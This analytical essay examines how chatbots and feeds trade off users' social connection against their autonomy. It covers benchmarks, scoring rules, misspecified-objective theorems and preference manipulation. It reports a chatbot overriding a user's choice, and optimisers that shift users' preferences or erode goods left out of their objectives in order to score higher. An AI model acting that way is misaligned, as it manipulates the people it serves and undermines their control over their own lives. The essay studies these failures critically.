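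All the users are simulated. For each criterion, one AI model writes three situations, each with one version for a teenager and one for an adult. Another model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, plays the user for up to six turns. It is given a character, a reason for seeking help and a hidden instruction to make the chatbot fail, and it applies pressure at set points, for instance by mentioning a deadline. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna then judges from the conversation whether the behaviour occurred. Ten chatbots were tested in a total of 48,540 conversations.

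| Area | Desirable behaviour present | Undesirable behaviour absent |
|---|---|---|
| Social relationships | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| All 809 criteria | 68.7% | 53.1% |

The chatbots did worse on agency than on relationships, but the criteria for agency may be harder to meet, so the gap doesn't show that chatbots harm autonomy more than connection. Developers can learn more by comparing chatbots on the same criteria. For example, the pass rate for avoiding undesirable behaviour towards relationships ranged from 17.3% for the worst chatbot to 83.3% for the best.

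One simulated user faced a choice much like Nadia's, between a stable job and a move that would help their career but reduce contact with family and friends. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra first suggested ways to compare the two. When the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it told them to turn the offer down, then admitted when challenged that it had been too certain. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues count this as a failure to leave the decision to the user. Terra should have been less certain, but a person who asks three times for an opinion has chosen to seek one, and a chatbot that never gives an opinion isn't clearly respecting their autonomy.

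The criteria for connection raise similar doubts. The chatbots avoided inviting further conversation in only 1.7% of the relevant tests. Some of these invitations are manipulative, such as the companion apps' sad goodbyes. But depending on how the judge reads the criterion, an assistant might also fail for telling Ruth, recently widowed and alone at eleven at night, that it is happy to keep talking.

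Archiwaranguprok and colleagues compared the judge with human experts and found that it agreed with the majority in 83.3% of cases. This is good but far from perfect. Two judges who each answered yes at random half the time would agree in 50% of cases. Where several experts rated the same conversations, pairs of them agreed between 44% and 73% of the time, depending on the criterion, so some of the judge's errors may reflect real disagreement about what good behaviour is.

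Another concern is that the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten chatbots tested. Luna and Terra, a model from the same family, had the two highest overall scores on both kinds of criteria. Their answers may have deserved those scores, but a judge might also favour answers that resemble its own. Scoring the same conversations with a judge from another company would help to settle this.

The overall score also counts every conversation equally, so a subject with more criteria has more influence, even though nobody decided that it was more important. When the researchers gave each set of tests equal weight instead, Luna fell from second to fourth at avoiding undesirable behaviour. They advise readers to look at the separate results, which are more useful for anyone interested in connection and autonomy.

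Even reliable scores would measure how chatbots behave, not how they affect the people who use them. The simulated users try to make the chatbots fail, so the failure rates don't show how often ordinary users meet the same behaviour. Six turns are also too few for someone to become dependent or drop a friend, and simulated users have no real friendships to affect. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that passing a test of support for agency doesn't show that users become more autonomous. To measure the effects on users, researchers would have to give real people chatbots with high and low scores for several months and ask them about their friendships and their sense of choice.

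## Combining connection and autonomy in one objective

Even a company that could measure connection and autonomy perfectly would need a rule for choosing between a design that is better for connection and one that is better for autonomy. Reasonable rules can lead to different choices from the same scores, so choosing a rule decides much of the trade-off.

Suppose a company tests three designs for a social feed and scores each from 0 to 10 for connection and autonomy. Design A alerts users whenever a friend posts and tells the friend who has seen the post, and scores 9 for connection and 3 for autonomy. Design B sends a summary of friends' news every evening and scores 5.5 for both. Design C shows friends' posts only when users look for them, and scores 4 for connection and 7.5 for autonomy. The table applies four rules to these invented scores.

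| Rule | Formula | A (9, 3) | B (5.5, 5.5) | C (4, 7.5) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | (connection + autonomy) / 2 | 6.00 | 5.50 | 5.75 | A |
| Geometric mean | √(connection × autonomy) | 5.20 | 5.50 | 5.48 | B |
| Floor of 6 on autonomy | Highest connection among designs with autonomy of at least 6 | Excluded | Excluded | 4 | C |
| Strict priority for autonomy | Highest autonomy, with connection as tie-breaker | 3 | 5.5 | 7.5 | C |

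### Weighted sums

The average is the simplest case of a weighted sum. *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the general form, in which each weight lies between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to 1. If w is the weight for connection:

score = w × connection + (1 − w) × autonomy

Like the additive model of needs, this rule ignores how little autonomy is left. With equal weights, the company would accept a fall in autonomy from 3 to 2 for a rise in connection from 9 to 10.

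No choice of weights leads to design B. If w is the weight on connection, A scores 3 + 6w and C scores 7.5 − 3.5w, so they tie at 5.84 when w is about 0.47. A wins above that weight and C wins below it. B always scores 5.5, so it loses even at the tie. A company that slowly raised the weight on connection would therefore jump from C straight to A. The weights that Benjamin and colleagues estimated from people's choices about their own lives would favour A, while those from votes on national policies could favour C.

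B is still a reasonable choice because it lies on the Pareto frontier. Moving from B to A reduces autonomy, and moving from B to C reduces connection. A design that scored 5 on both would not be on the frontier, since B scores higher on both. But on a graph of the two scores, B lies below the straight line between A and C, so no weighted sum of the scores can rank it first. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) give this as one of their objections to systems that pursue a weighted combination of goals.

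Missing B matters less if the company can alternate between A and C. If it uses A in 30% of sessions and C in 70%, average connection is 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.5, the same as for B. Average autonomy is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 7.5 = 6.15, which is higher than B's 5.5. If only averages matter, this mix is better than B.

But no session is like the average. In three sessions out of ten, users face the full pressure of design A, and friends who got an instant reply on Monday may expect another on Tuesday. The company could also reach the same averages by giving 30% of its users design A permanently. Those users would have an autonomy score of 3 every day, and other users' higher scores would not benefit them.

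### Geometric means and the choice of scale

The geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them, so an extra point counts more on the lower-scoring facet. Starting from design A, an extra point of autonomy raises the result from 5.20 to 6.00, while an extra point of connection raises it only to 5.48. This fits the diminishing returns that may explain the apparent benefit of balanced needs. A score of zero on either facet makes the result zero.

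B wins under this rule, but only just. The company can give the facets different weights by raising each score to a power:

score = connection^w × autonomy^(1 − w)

B then comes first only if w is between about 0.49 and 0.55. A comes first above that range and C below it, so the company still has to choose weights when it uses a geometric mean.

The company also has to decide whether to apply the formula before or after averaging the sessions. If it alternates between A and C as before, averaging the sessions' geometric means gives 0.3 × 5.20 + 0.7 × 5.48 = 5.39, which is worse than B. Averaging each facet across sessions and then taking the geometric mean gives √(5.5 × 6.15) = 5.82, which is better than B. The first method suits someone who wants every evening to be balanced, while the second suits someone who is happy with a hectic weekend if the rest of the week is quiet.

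The result also depends on where the scale starts, which is a less obvious weakness. If the company adds 10 to every score, A gets √(19 × 13) = 15.72, B gets 15.50 and C gets √(14 × 17.5) = 15.65, so A now ranks first. Even adding 1, which relabels a scale of 0 to 10 as 1 to 11, puts C ahead of B by 6.52 to 6.50. The users' lives are the same in every case. A geometric mean makes sense only if zero means a complete absence of the thing measured, and the lowest answer on a questionnaire rarely means that.

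Weighted sums don't have this problem, since adding the same number to every score doesn't change the ranking. But the ranking can change with the size of the units. If the company scores autonomy out of 20 and connection out of 10, equal weights give A 7.5, B 8.25 and C 9.5, so C wins. The geometric mean would still pick B. Before using either rule, the company should check whether a reasonable change of scale would change the winner.

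### Floors and strict priorities

A floor depends less on the choice of scale, because relabelling the scale changes nothing as long as the company moves the floor along with the scores. But the level of the floor can determine which design the company chooses. If it picks the design with the most connection among those that qualify, it will choose A with a floor of 3, B with a floor of 5 and C with a floor of 6. No design meets a floor of 8, so the company would have to build another design or lower the floor.

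Floors also let tiny differences in score decide between designs. A design scoring 9 for connection and 5.9 for autonomy would miss the autonomy floor by a tenth of a point and lose to C, which scores five points lower for connection. No questionnaire is precise enough to justify so large a difference in treatment. Research on needs doesn't supply an exact level for the floor either, since the minimum levels that Ding and Kuvaas found at work are little evidence of how free people should feel when using a feed.

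If the floor applies to averages, the company can also get round it. Using A in a third of sessions and C in the rest gives an average autonomy score of exactly 6, so the company can still use the design the floor was meant to exclude. To protect people, the floor has to apply to each user and probably to each session.

A strict priority rule goes further than a floor by comparing designs on autonomy alone and using connection only to break ties. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic rule because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second. Under this rule, the company picks C. If connection came first instead, it would pick A.

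This rule would in effect ignore connection, which counts only when designs tie on autonomy, because measured scores rarely tie exactly. For example, C would beat a design scoring 9 for connection and 7.4 for autonomy, so users would give up five points of connection for a tenth of a point of autonomy.

The company could soften the rule by treating autonomy scores within half a point of each other as tied, but this can produce a circle. Suppose design D scores 5 for connection and 7.1 for autonomy, and design E scores 6 and 6.7. D beats C, because their autonomy scores count as tied and D has more connection. E beats D for the same reason. But C beats E, because its autonomy score is 0.8 higher, which is too much for a tie. Software that switched whenever it found a better design would never settle on one. A fixed floor avoids the circle, since each design either qualifies or doesn't.

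### Which rule fits which view of autonomy

Someone who regards autonomy as one good among several can combine it with connection using a weighted sum or a geometric mean. The weighted sum fits if a given gain in connection always makes up for the same loss of autonomy. The geometric mean fits better if losing the same amount of autonomy does more harm to people who have little of it.

Neither quite fits the view that autonomy is a condition on other goods. On that view, contact that a user doesn't endorse is worth nothing to her, so the formula should count only the part she endorses:

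score = connection × share of the contact that users endorse

Suppose users endorse a third of the contact that A produces, 80% of B's and all of C's. The scores are then 3.0, 4.4 and 4.0, so B scores highest. The geometric mean also falls to zero when autonomy does, but it keeps rising with autonomy after users endorse all their contact, and it is zero for someone who is content with no social contact.

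A floor comes closest to the view that autonomy limits what others may do, but it applies to how autonomous people end up rather than how the company treats them. Daniel's app secretly delayed his invitations, and he might still have given it 8 out of 10 for autonomy because he felt no pressure. A company that accepts the limit has to rule out deceptive designs before it scores any of them. It can then choose between the honest ones by any rule.

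### A combined score in use

The Flourishing AI Benchmark, one of the test sets that ImpactBench draws on, uses geometric means to score chatbots. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) put 1,229 questions to 28 language models and scored each model on seven dimensions, which include close social relationships but not autonomy.

Each dimension has three component scores out of 100. One is the share of factual questions that the model answers correctly. Another is the average mark that AI judges give its advice on that dimension. The last is the average mark for its advice on other subjects when a judge considers the dimension relevant, as when an answer about retirement savings suggests talking to one's family. The benchmark combines them as follows:

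dimension score = cube root of (factual score × advice score × related-advice score)

total score = seventh root of the product of the seven dimension scores

OpenAI's o3 model came first. On relationships, its three component scores were 69, 89 and 79, which give 78.6, and Hilliard and colleagues report 79. Its seven dimension scores were:

| Dimension | o3's score |
|---|---|
| Character and virtue | 87 |
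| Close social relationships | 79 |
| Happiness and life satisfaction | 68 |
| Meaning and purpose | 66 |
| Mental and physical health | 83 |
| Financial and material stability | 88 |
| Faith and spirituality | 43 |

The seventh root of their product is 71.6, which rounds to the reported total of 72. An ordinary average would be 73.4. Developers have since replaced the models of 2025, but these scores still show how the formula behaves.

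Hilliard and colleagues chose the geometric mean so that strength in one area could not mask weakness in another. The formula does favour improving the weakest dimension. Ten more points on faith would add 2.2 to o3's total, while ten more on finances would add 1.1. But the penalty for a weak score is mild in practice. The model o3 came first despite scoring 43 on faith, and if it had scored 40 on relationships instead of 79, its total would have been 65, still in the top ten. A company that wants to prevent serious weaknesses also needs to set a minimum score for each dimension.

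The choice of dimensions matters more than the choice of average. Without the faith dimension, which Hilliard and colleagues added to a framework from Harvard, o3's total would be 78.0. Because the benchmark has no term for autonomy, a chatbot that made people's decisions for them would lose marks only if this also hurt one of the seven dimensions it scores. The scoring may also discourage restraint, because an answer that is useless by "deferring or not answering" gets the same minimum mark as a harmful one. A chatbot that left Nadia to choose between two lives herself might get zero if the judge counted its answer as deferring.

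### What an optimiser does to goods its objective omits

An optimiser that leaves out autonomy could do damage, whereas a benchmark with the same gap only gives an incomplete picture. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem about how bad this damage can get. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine maximises it.

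One of their examples is a feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The feed's total value is the sum of its scores on these four, and users' limited attention means the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the feed starts with low scores on those two and high scores on the others.

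| Stage | Revenue, engagement, diversity, community | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the feed improves, because revenue and engagement were low and could be raised with little loss of diversity. After the halfway point, each further gain is smaller than the loss it causes, but the objective keeps rising and so doesn't reveal the problem. The machine stops only when it can't reduce diversity and community any further.

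The damage in this example is limited because no score can fall below zero. The theorem shows that if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the total can end up below any given level. It requires that no attribute can rise or fall without limit among the possible outcomes above any given level of value. Loosely, changing the world too far in any direction leads to an outcome that is either impossible or bad.

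The proof starts from an objective that includes connection but not autonomy. Of all the possible outcomes that are at least tolerable, one has the most connection. From there, the machine can still reduce people's autonomy a little more and use what this frees up to add a little connection. The result has more connection than any tolerable outcome, so it can't be tolerable. A machine that keeps pushing connection towards its maximum must therefore end up with an intolerable outcome. The argument applies to any omitted good and to any machine that optimises thoroughly enough, whatever method it uses.

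Real feeds don't satisfy all of the theorem's assumptions. A user has only so much autonomy to lose, and she can delete the app. The theorem also requires that the system can keep turning lost autonomy into more connection indefinitely. That seems doubtful for real closeness, since people get less out of contact that others force on them. It is more plausible for a proxy such as replies, which guilt can keep producing even though it may not bring friends closer. The theorem is therefore more worrying for a company that maximises comments than for one that could maximise friendship.

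Adding autonomy to the objective wouldn't remove the problem either, because people care about more than connection and autonomy. A feed that maximised the geometric mean of the two might make people lose sleep, as long as they felt free and close to their friends while staying up.

### Changing the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to make the machine leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. Any gain on the objective is then a real gain, because nothing else has changed. This is difficult because the machine would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed. For example, a feed can hardly increase contact between friends without changing how they spend their evenings.

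The other remedy is to keep revising the objective. At each review, the person chooses the attributes that currently bring the most extra value for the resources they use. Improvement is guaranteed only if the machine wastes nothing, moves slowly enough for people to react and doesn't interfere with the revisions. If it can waste resources freely, the only sure way to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once.

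The two remedies work best together. At each review, the person picks the attribute that most needs more resources and the one that can most easily do with fewer. The machine then moves resources from the second to the first and leaves the other attributes unchanged. In the example, it could first trade diversity for revenue until both reach 5, which raises the total from 16 to 18. It could then trade community wellbeing for engagement and reach 20, the highest possible total.

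This shows that an imperfect objective can lead to the best outcome if people correct it often enough and know at every step how much each attribute matters. If a company reviews its feed's weights every quarter but gets wellbeing survey results only once a year, it would be revising the weights mostly by guesswork.

A simpler precaution is to optimise less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss limiting how hard a system optimises. In the example, stopping partway would have been ideal. But a company that tracked only revenue and engagement wouldn't have known when to stop, because both were still rising.

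### Whether one reward is enough

Revising the balance between goods is easier if the system keeps a separate score for each. Many systems don't, because they learn from a reward, a single number that measures how well they have just done. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximising such a number could account for all the abilities that make up intelligence. They acknowledged that agents can have several goals, but said one reward can represent weighted combinations of them. They also regarded using a single reward as the general approach, and methods that handle several objectives as solutions to special cases.

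In their reply, Vamplew and colleagues say they think multiple rewards are the more general case, because a system that can handle any number of rewards can also handle one. They add that weighted sums miss some good compromises, as the feed company found with design B, and that a strict priority rule can't be written as a single score.

Both technical points are correct but apply more narrowly than they seem to. The geometric mean is also a single number, and B scores highest on it. The claim about priority rules holds when autonomy is measured on a continuous scale. If the company rounds both scores to a tenth of a point, it can give autonomy priority by scoring each option as 200 × autonomy + connection. The smallest difference in autonomy is then worth 20 points, more than any difference in connection can offset.

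A single reward also has trouble with goals that span several sessions. Learning systems usually add up rewards as they go, so the company would have to score each session separately. Suppose it wants users to get design A in exactly three sessions out of ten. If A earns a higher reward than C, the system will always use A, and if C earns more, it will always use C. If they earn the same, using A in three sessions scores no better than using it in eight. The company could solve this by letting the system count past sessions, but a reward that depends only on the current session can't express the goal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves more generally that no reward of this kind can express some tasks, and offers efficient methods for checking whether a given task is one of them.

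*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) sets out the conditions under which a single reward can express a goal, without affirming or rejecting the idea that rewards can express all goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward cannot express goals that allow for incomparable or incommensurable options. This matters most here because Nadia's two lives may be such options.

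Vamplew and colleagues also use biology to argue against a single score. Animals have separate drives for food, water, company and avoiding pain, and their brains value food more when they are hungry. This is weak evidence, because a single formula with diminishing returns would also give food more value when an animal is hungry. It also doesn't follow that engineers should copy evolution.

Their practical argument is stronger. If the feed company stores only the averages 6.0, 5.5 and 5.75, it can't tell which design to use when a user decides she wants more freedom. If it stores both scores for each design, it can apply her new weights without running another test. It can also explain its choice to her, for instance that A would bring her more contact but leave her feeling less free. Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle in which a system learns a range of good options, picks one according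 to the current priorities and acts on it. An overseer then reviews the result and can change the priorities or the list of goals.

Separate scores also help a system detect a trade-off it hasn't faced before. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory, run by a system that has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system could ask a person what to do, or shut down if nobody answers. They accept that such oversight might fail with a system capable of deceiving its overseers.

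Any system eventually has to act, and if its choices are consistent, a single ranking could describe them. But the sensible course is to keep connection and autonomy separate until a decision requires combining them.

### Training chatbots for more than approval

Chatbot developers often train models on people's preferences between two replies, which combines everything a person likes about a reply into one judgement from the start. Someone may prefer a reply for its warmth, its respect for her choices or its flattery, but the data record only which reply she preferred.

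Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this works when people can judge an answer immediately, as with computer code, but fails when they ask about relationships or hard decisions. They want developers to offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at long-term wellbeing. Training would reward later outcomes, such as less regret and steady progress towards a user's goals, with constraints against harm to other people. Users would choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them. The assistant would have to justify any disagreement, and users could always overrule it.

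In terms of the feed example, this combines an objective with limits instead of adding everything together. The difference would matter for Ruth, the widow who writes to an assistant late at night. If a developer averaged connection and autonomy, a reply that made her feel guilty about going to bed could offset its harm to her autonomy by increasing closeness. If the developer first excluded replies that put pressure on her, that reply would be ruled out however much closeness it added.

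The proposal treats autonomy mainly as the user's control over the assistant, not as a quantity to maximise. This avoids some of the problems with scales and weights, but it helps only people who know what kind of assistant they need. Anderson and colleagues also compare a good assistant to a parent who refuses a child's requests for sweets. That comparison doesn't fit well with their rule that users can overrule the assistant, because children usually can't overrule their parents. Their comparison with a mentor fits better, because an adult can ignore a mentor's advice.

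Training would be the hardest part. As Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, it tends to follow whatever signal is quick and plentiful. If Ruth makes up with her daughter in the spring, the developer can't easily tell which of a hundred conversations helped. If the developer relies instead on how supported Ruth says she feels each night, the problem of flattery returns.

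## Who sets the balance when priorities differ and change

The right balance between connection and autonomy can change within one person's life. Van der Maden and colleagues give the example of a newcomer to a city who wants less company once she has settled in. They add that there is no single right way to balance one person's wellbeing against their family's, since family members are likely to value different things. They suggest that platforms keep many strategies available and adjust in small steps.

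Suppose Nadia has moved to the city after all. In September she asks an app to suggest something sociable five nights a week. By April she has friends and wants two. She will know that her priorities have changed before anyone else does, which is a good reason to let users set the balance themselves. Weights from surveys describe what thousands of people care about on average. A record of her evenings might show that she goes out less, but not whether she is content or lonely. A setting also lets her make the choice herself.

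However, the app may have affected what she wants. If it has told her all winter what she would miss by staying in, she may still ask for five nights in April, and the app would then be following a preference it had influenced.

### When software changes what people want

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a formal treatment. In the standard model, one reward function scores every step, and the system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she judges what the system does. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. The total becomes:

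total = R_θ(step 1) + R_θ(step 2) + R_θ(step 3) + …

The formula is incomplete until someone decides which θ to use at each step.

In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want his feed to show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a believer and wants to see them all the time. He scores each showing at −100 before he becomes a believer and +100 afterwards. Suppose showing him none scores 0. If each step is scored by what Bob wants at that moment, the feed loses 100 on the first showing and gains 100 on each of the next two, for a total of +100. A feed that plans at least three steps ahead therefore does best by converting him. By Bob's original preferences, the same three steps score −300. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best by both Bob's current preferences and those he could come to have.

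The answer to the example seems obvious only because of the story attached to it. Suppose the feed instead shows a shy man invitations to a choir, which he dislikes at first and comes to love. Many people would welcome that change, even though the numbers could be the same. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone is sometimes not enough to identify which influence is acceptable.

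A system's incentive to influence people can grow as it plans further ahead. Suppose Nadia gives a typical evening suggested by her app a rating of 6. If she became uneasy whenever she was alone, she would rate it 8, because almost any company would do. Making her uneasy would take ten evenings of unwelcome nudging, each rated 3. Over 25 evenings, her ratings would total 150 either way (10 × 3 + 15 × 8 = 25 × 6). Over 100 evenings, they would total 750 if the app made her uneasy and 600 if it left her alone. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for people with two possible cognitive states who can't return to the first. If the second state brings a higher average reward in the long run, a system that maximises moment-to-moment satisfaction will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

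Planning less far ahead is only a partial remedy. A feed optimised only for the next click is rewarded for showing clickbait, because its objective leaves out the later loss of trust that a longer planning horizon could include.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose preferences count.

| Objective | Preferences used to judge the outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
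| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final | Those she has at the end | Ignores her earlier objections |
| Initial | Those she has at the start | Can hold her to wishes she has outgrown |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
| Constrained real-time | Those she has at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often permits little besides doing nothing |
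| Myopic | Those she has now, one step at a time | Still allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| Unanimous | Every set she could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

The initial objective would keep Nadia going out five nights a week even after she had settled in. Asking her again every few months would help if she had changed her mind on her own, but less if the app had changed it. Bob the believer, for example, would request more conspiracy theories if asked what he wanted.

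Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, the unanimous objective, allows an action only if every version of the person would find the results at least as good as if the system did nothing. This rules out converting Bob, but it could also rule out a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people, if some possible version of the user would object. Designers can therefore limit a system to benefits that nobody disputes, which may leave it doing almost nothing, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong.

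The examples are simple and invented, so they prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often real products fail. But Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows exactly what people want and how their wishes will change, so better data alone wouldn't remove the problem.

Their model also cannot directly represent a person's wishes about being influenced, though they acknowledge that doing so would help to describe autonomy. Nadia might tell the app, "Push me to go out until Christmas, then stop." That instruction would distinguish nudges she has authorised from nudges she hasn't, even if both had the same effect on her.

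*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may change people's preferences. The limit applies to the gap between the preferences a person develops with the system and those she would develop under some baseline:

total influence = sum of the gaps at each step ≤ the permitted budget

A second limit applies to each step. Suppose that over four successive months, Nadia would have wanted 5, 4, 3 and 2 nights out a week without the app, but wants 5, 5, 4 and 4 with it. The gaps are 0, 1, 1 and 2, which total 4, so the app has exceeded a budget of 3.

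Nobody can observe what Nadia would have wanted without the app. A company could estimate the average effect by giving some randomly chosen newcomers a version that lists events without nudging anyone, then comparing the settings people choose six months later. If the nudged group asks for four nights a week and the other group for two, the nudges have changed what people want. The size of the gap doesn't show whether the change did them good, so the company would still have to judge that. A limit on how much an app may change people's preferences, if strict enough to stop a manipulative app, might also rule out the kind of change a good therapist helps people make.

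### Controls for users

Companies have given users more control over feeds and chatbots. In December 2025, Instagram began letting some users see and edit the topics behind its video recommendations, and OpenAI let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's replies sound. In the European Union, the largest platforms must also offer a version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

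These controls affect the balance between connection and autonomy only indirectly. Nadia can ask for more hiking videos, but not for a feed that is easier to leave. A less enthusiastic chatbot might be easier to stop talking to, though OpenAI offers that setting as a matter of style. A direct control over the balance would let her set how often an app encourages her to see people, and when it should stop.

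People also have to use the controls. In the self-control experiment, 89% of participants used time limits, but the researchers had helped them set the limits up. Use can be far lower when people have to find a tool themselves. Evan Spiegel, the chief executive of Snapchat's parent company, told a US Senate committee in January 2024 that about 200,000 parents used the app's parental controls, or about one for every hundred of its 20 million teenage users in the United States. Parents may be less motivated to supervise someone else's account than to change their own, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many people would adjust a feed.

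A setting can be worth offering even if few users change it. If 2% of users change it and each gains a lot, the company has helped them without imposing anything on anyone else. But the other 98% still get whatever balance the company chose.

### What developers have published

For chatbots, that choice appears partly in documents describing how developers want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI wants people to be able to examine and question the document's trade-offs, and that the company revises it in response to real use and public feedback.

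The Model Spec has a section called "Respect real-world ties". *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* quotes a statement by OpenAI's Jason Wolfe that the section aims to keep people connected to the wider world and to avoid patterns that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The section has "root-level" authority, so neither users nor businesses that build on the model can switch it off.

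Anthropic relies less on fixed rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask the company's Claude models to weigh users' requests against their deeper goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing. Autonomy means a user's right to decide matters within her own life. Wellbeing includes her long-term flourishing, which Claude should care about "without being paternalistic or dishonest". The document gives neither a numerical weight.

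| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the assistant | Avoid encouraging emotional reliance | Accept reliance that the user would endorse on reflection |
| Other relationships | Keep users connected to the wider world | Offer emotional support while caring that users have other sources of it |
| User choice | Users can't switch off the section on real-world ties | Users decide about their own lives, though Claude may voice concerns |

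The two approaches could differ for the night-shift nurse who, on reflection, approves of her early-morning talks with a chatbot. Her reliance is acceptable under Anthropic's test. OpenAI's section wouldn't require the chatbot to turn her away, but it gives the chatbot a reason to be cautious about becoming a habit, even one she approves of.

Each approach has drawbacks. A model has to guess what a user would endorse on reflection, and its conversations with her may have influenced that. Rules are easier to predict and check, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge, but they can fit unusual cases badly. Askell and colleagues give the example of a rule to recommend professional help whenever a user raises an emotional topic. They worry that a model trained to follow it even when it doesn't help the user might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. That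 is a prediction about training, and it doesn't count against every rule, since following a ban on making users feel guilty for leaving, for example, would rarely be a mistake.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* announced that emotional reliance would become one of the standard safety tests for new models, and that ChatGPT should guide people towards friends, family or a professional when appropriate. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of replies about emotional dependence that complied with OpenAI's rules rose from 50% to 97% after an update. OpenAI's own test measures whether the model gives the replies the company considers right, but not whether users see more of their friends.

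Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* reports on suicide, self-harm and sycophancy. Less flattery should help users make their own decisions, but a model could pass a test for flattery and still become someone's only confidant.

### Asking a community

Neither company's users vote on these documents. Design researchers at Delft University of Technology have developed a method that involves the people affected much earlier. *Developing and evaluating a design method for positive artificial intelligence* (Van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert, 2024) divides it into four steps, supported by continuous measurement. The third column of the table below applies these steps to an invented app for students.

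| Step | What designers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualise | Find out what wellbeing means to the people concerned | First-year students say they are lonely, while final-year students say they can never study undisturbed |
| Operationalise | Turn the findings into measures | Ask how often students lack company and how often they feel pressed to reply |
| Design | Develop and prototype changes | Offer group introductions, and a quiet mode that senders can see |
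| Implement | Build the changes and put them into use | Release both features and ask the same questions next term |

The designers then return to the first step, because needs change. The next group of first-years may already know each other from an online forum, for instance. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that assistants aimed at users' current preferences fail to allow for changes in those users or in society. Repeating the first step gives the designers a chance to notice such changes.

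*Designing Positive AI* (Van der Maden, 2024) draws on My Wellness Check, a project at Delft University of Technology during the COVID-19 pandemic that involved 20,311 participants in seven studies over two years. Students and staff helped to design the questionnaires and the university's responses. In an experiment with 1,719 participants, the university's questionnaire compared favourably with a general wellbeing questionnaire and with one made for the same kind of setting. This supports asking local people what to measure, though a better questionnaire doesn't by itself improve anyone's life.

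The evidence for the full method is thinner. Novice designers used it in three student projects, on dating, nutrition and music streaming. Experts gave the resulting concepts moderately high ratings for feasibility, desirability and the plausibility of their intended benefits. Van der Maden considers this substantial evidence that the method works in real-world applications, but he, Lomas and Hekkert call it "preliminary validation" in their joint paper. The second description is more accurate, because an expert's opinion that a dating app would plausibly help people doesn't show whether it did. Van der Maden acknowledges that no company has yet put the method into practice, and that it lacks guidance on how to give everyone a fair part in the process.

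Fair participation matters because a community can overrule its members as easily as a company can. If 70% of the students vote for an app that shows when everyone is free, the other 30% lose some privacy and have to find excuses to refuse more invitations. The students who most need company may also be the least likely to attend a workshop. A community is well placed to decide an app's options and default settings, but it has a weaker claim to decide how often any one student should go out.

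### What legislators protect

Laws can reach companies that would never adopt such a method. California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users that a companion is software if a reasonable person might think it was human. They must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a person and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

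China's rules on human-like AI services came into force on 15 July 2026. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 went further than California's law. It would have barred providers from designing services to replace human contact or create dependence, and from obstructing users who wanted to leave. It also called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a guardian's consent before a minor could use a service for emotional companionship, and a human to take over when a user expressed an intention to die.

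European action has concentrated on platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act bans interfaces that manipulate users or impair their ability to make free decisions. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breaks that law, citing infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The finding is not final, and TikTok has a right to respond. The Commission also plans a Digital Fairness Act to deal with addictive design more broadly.

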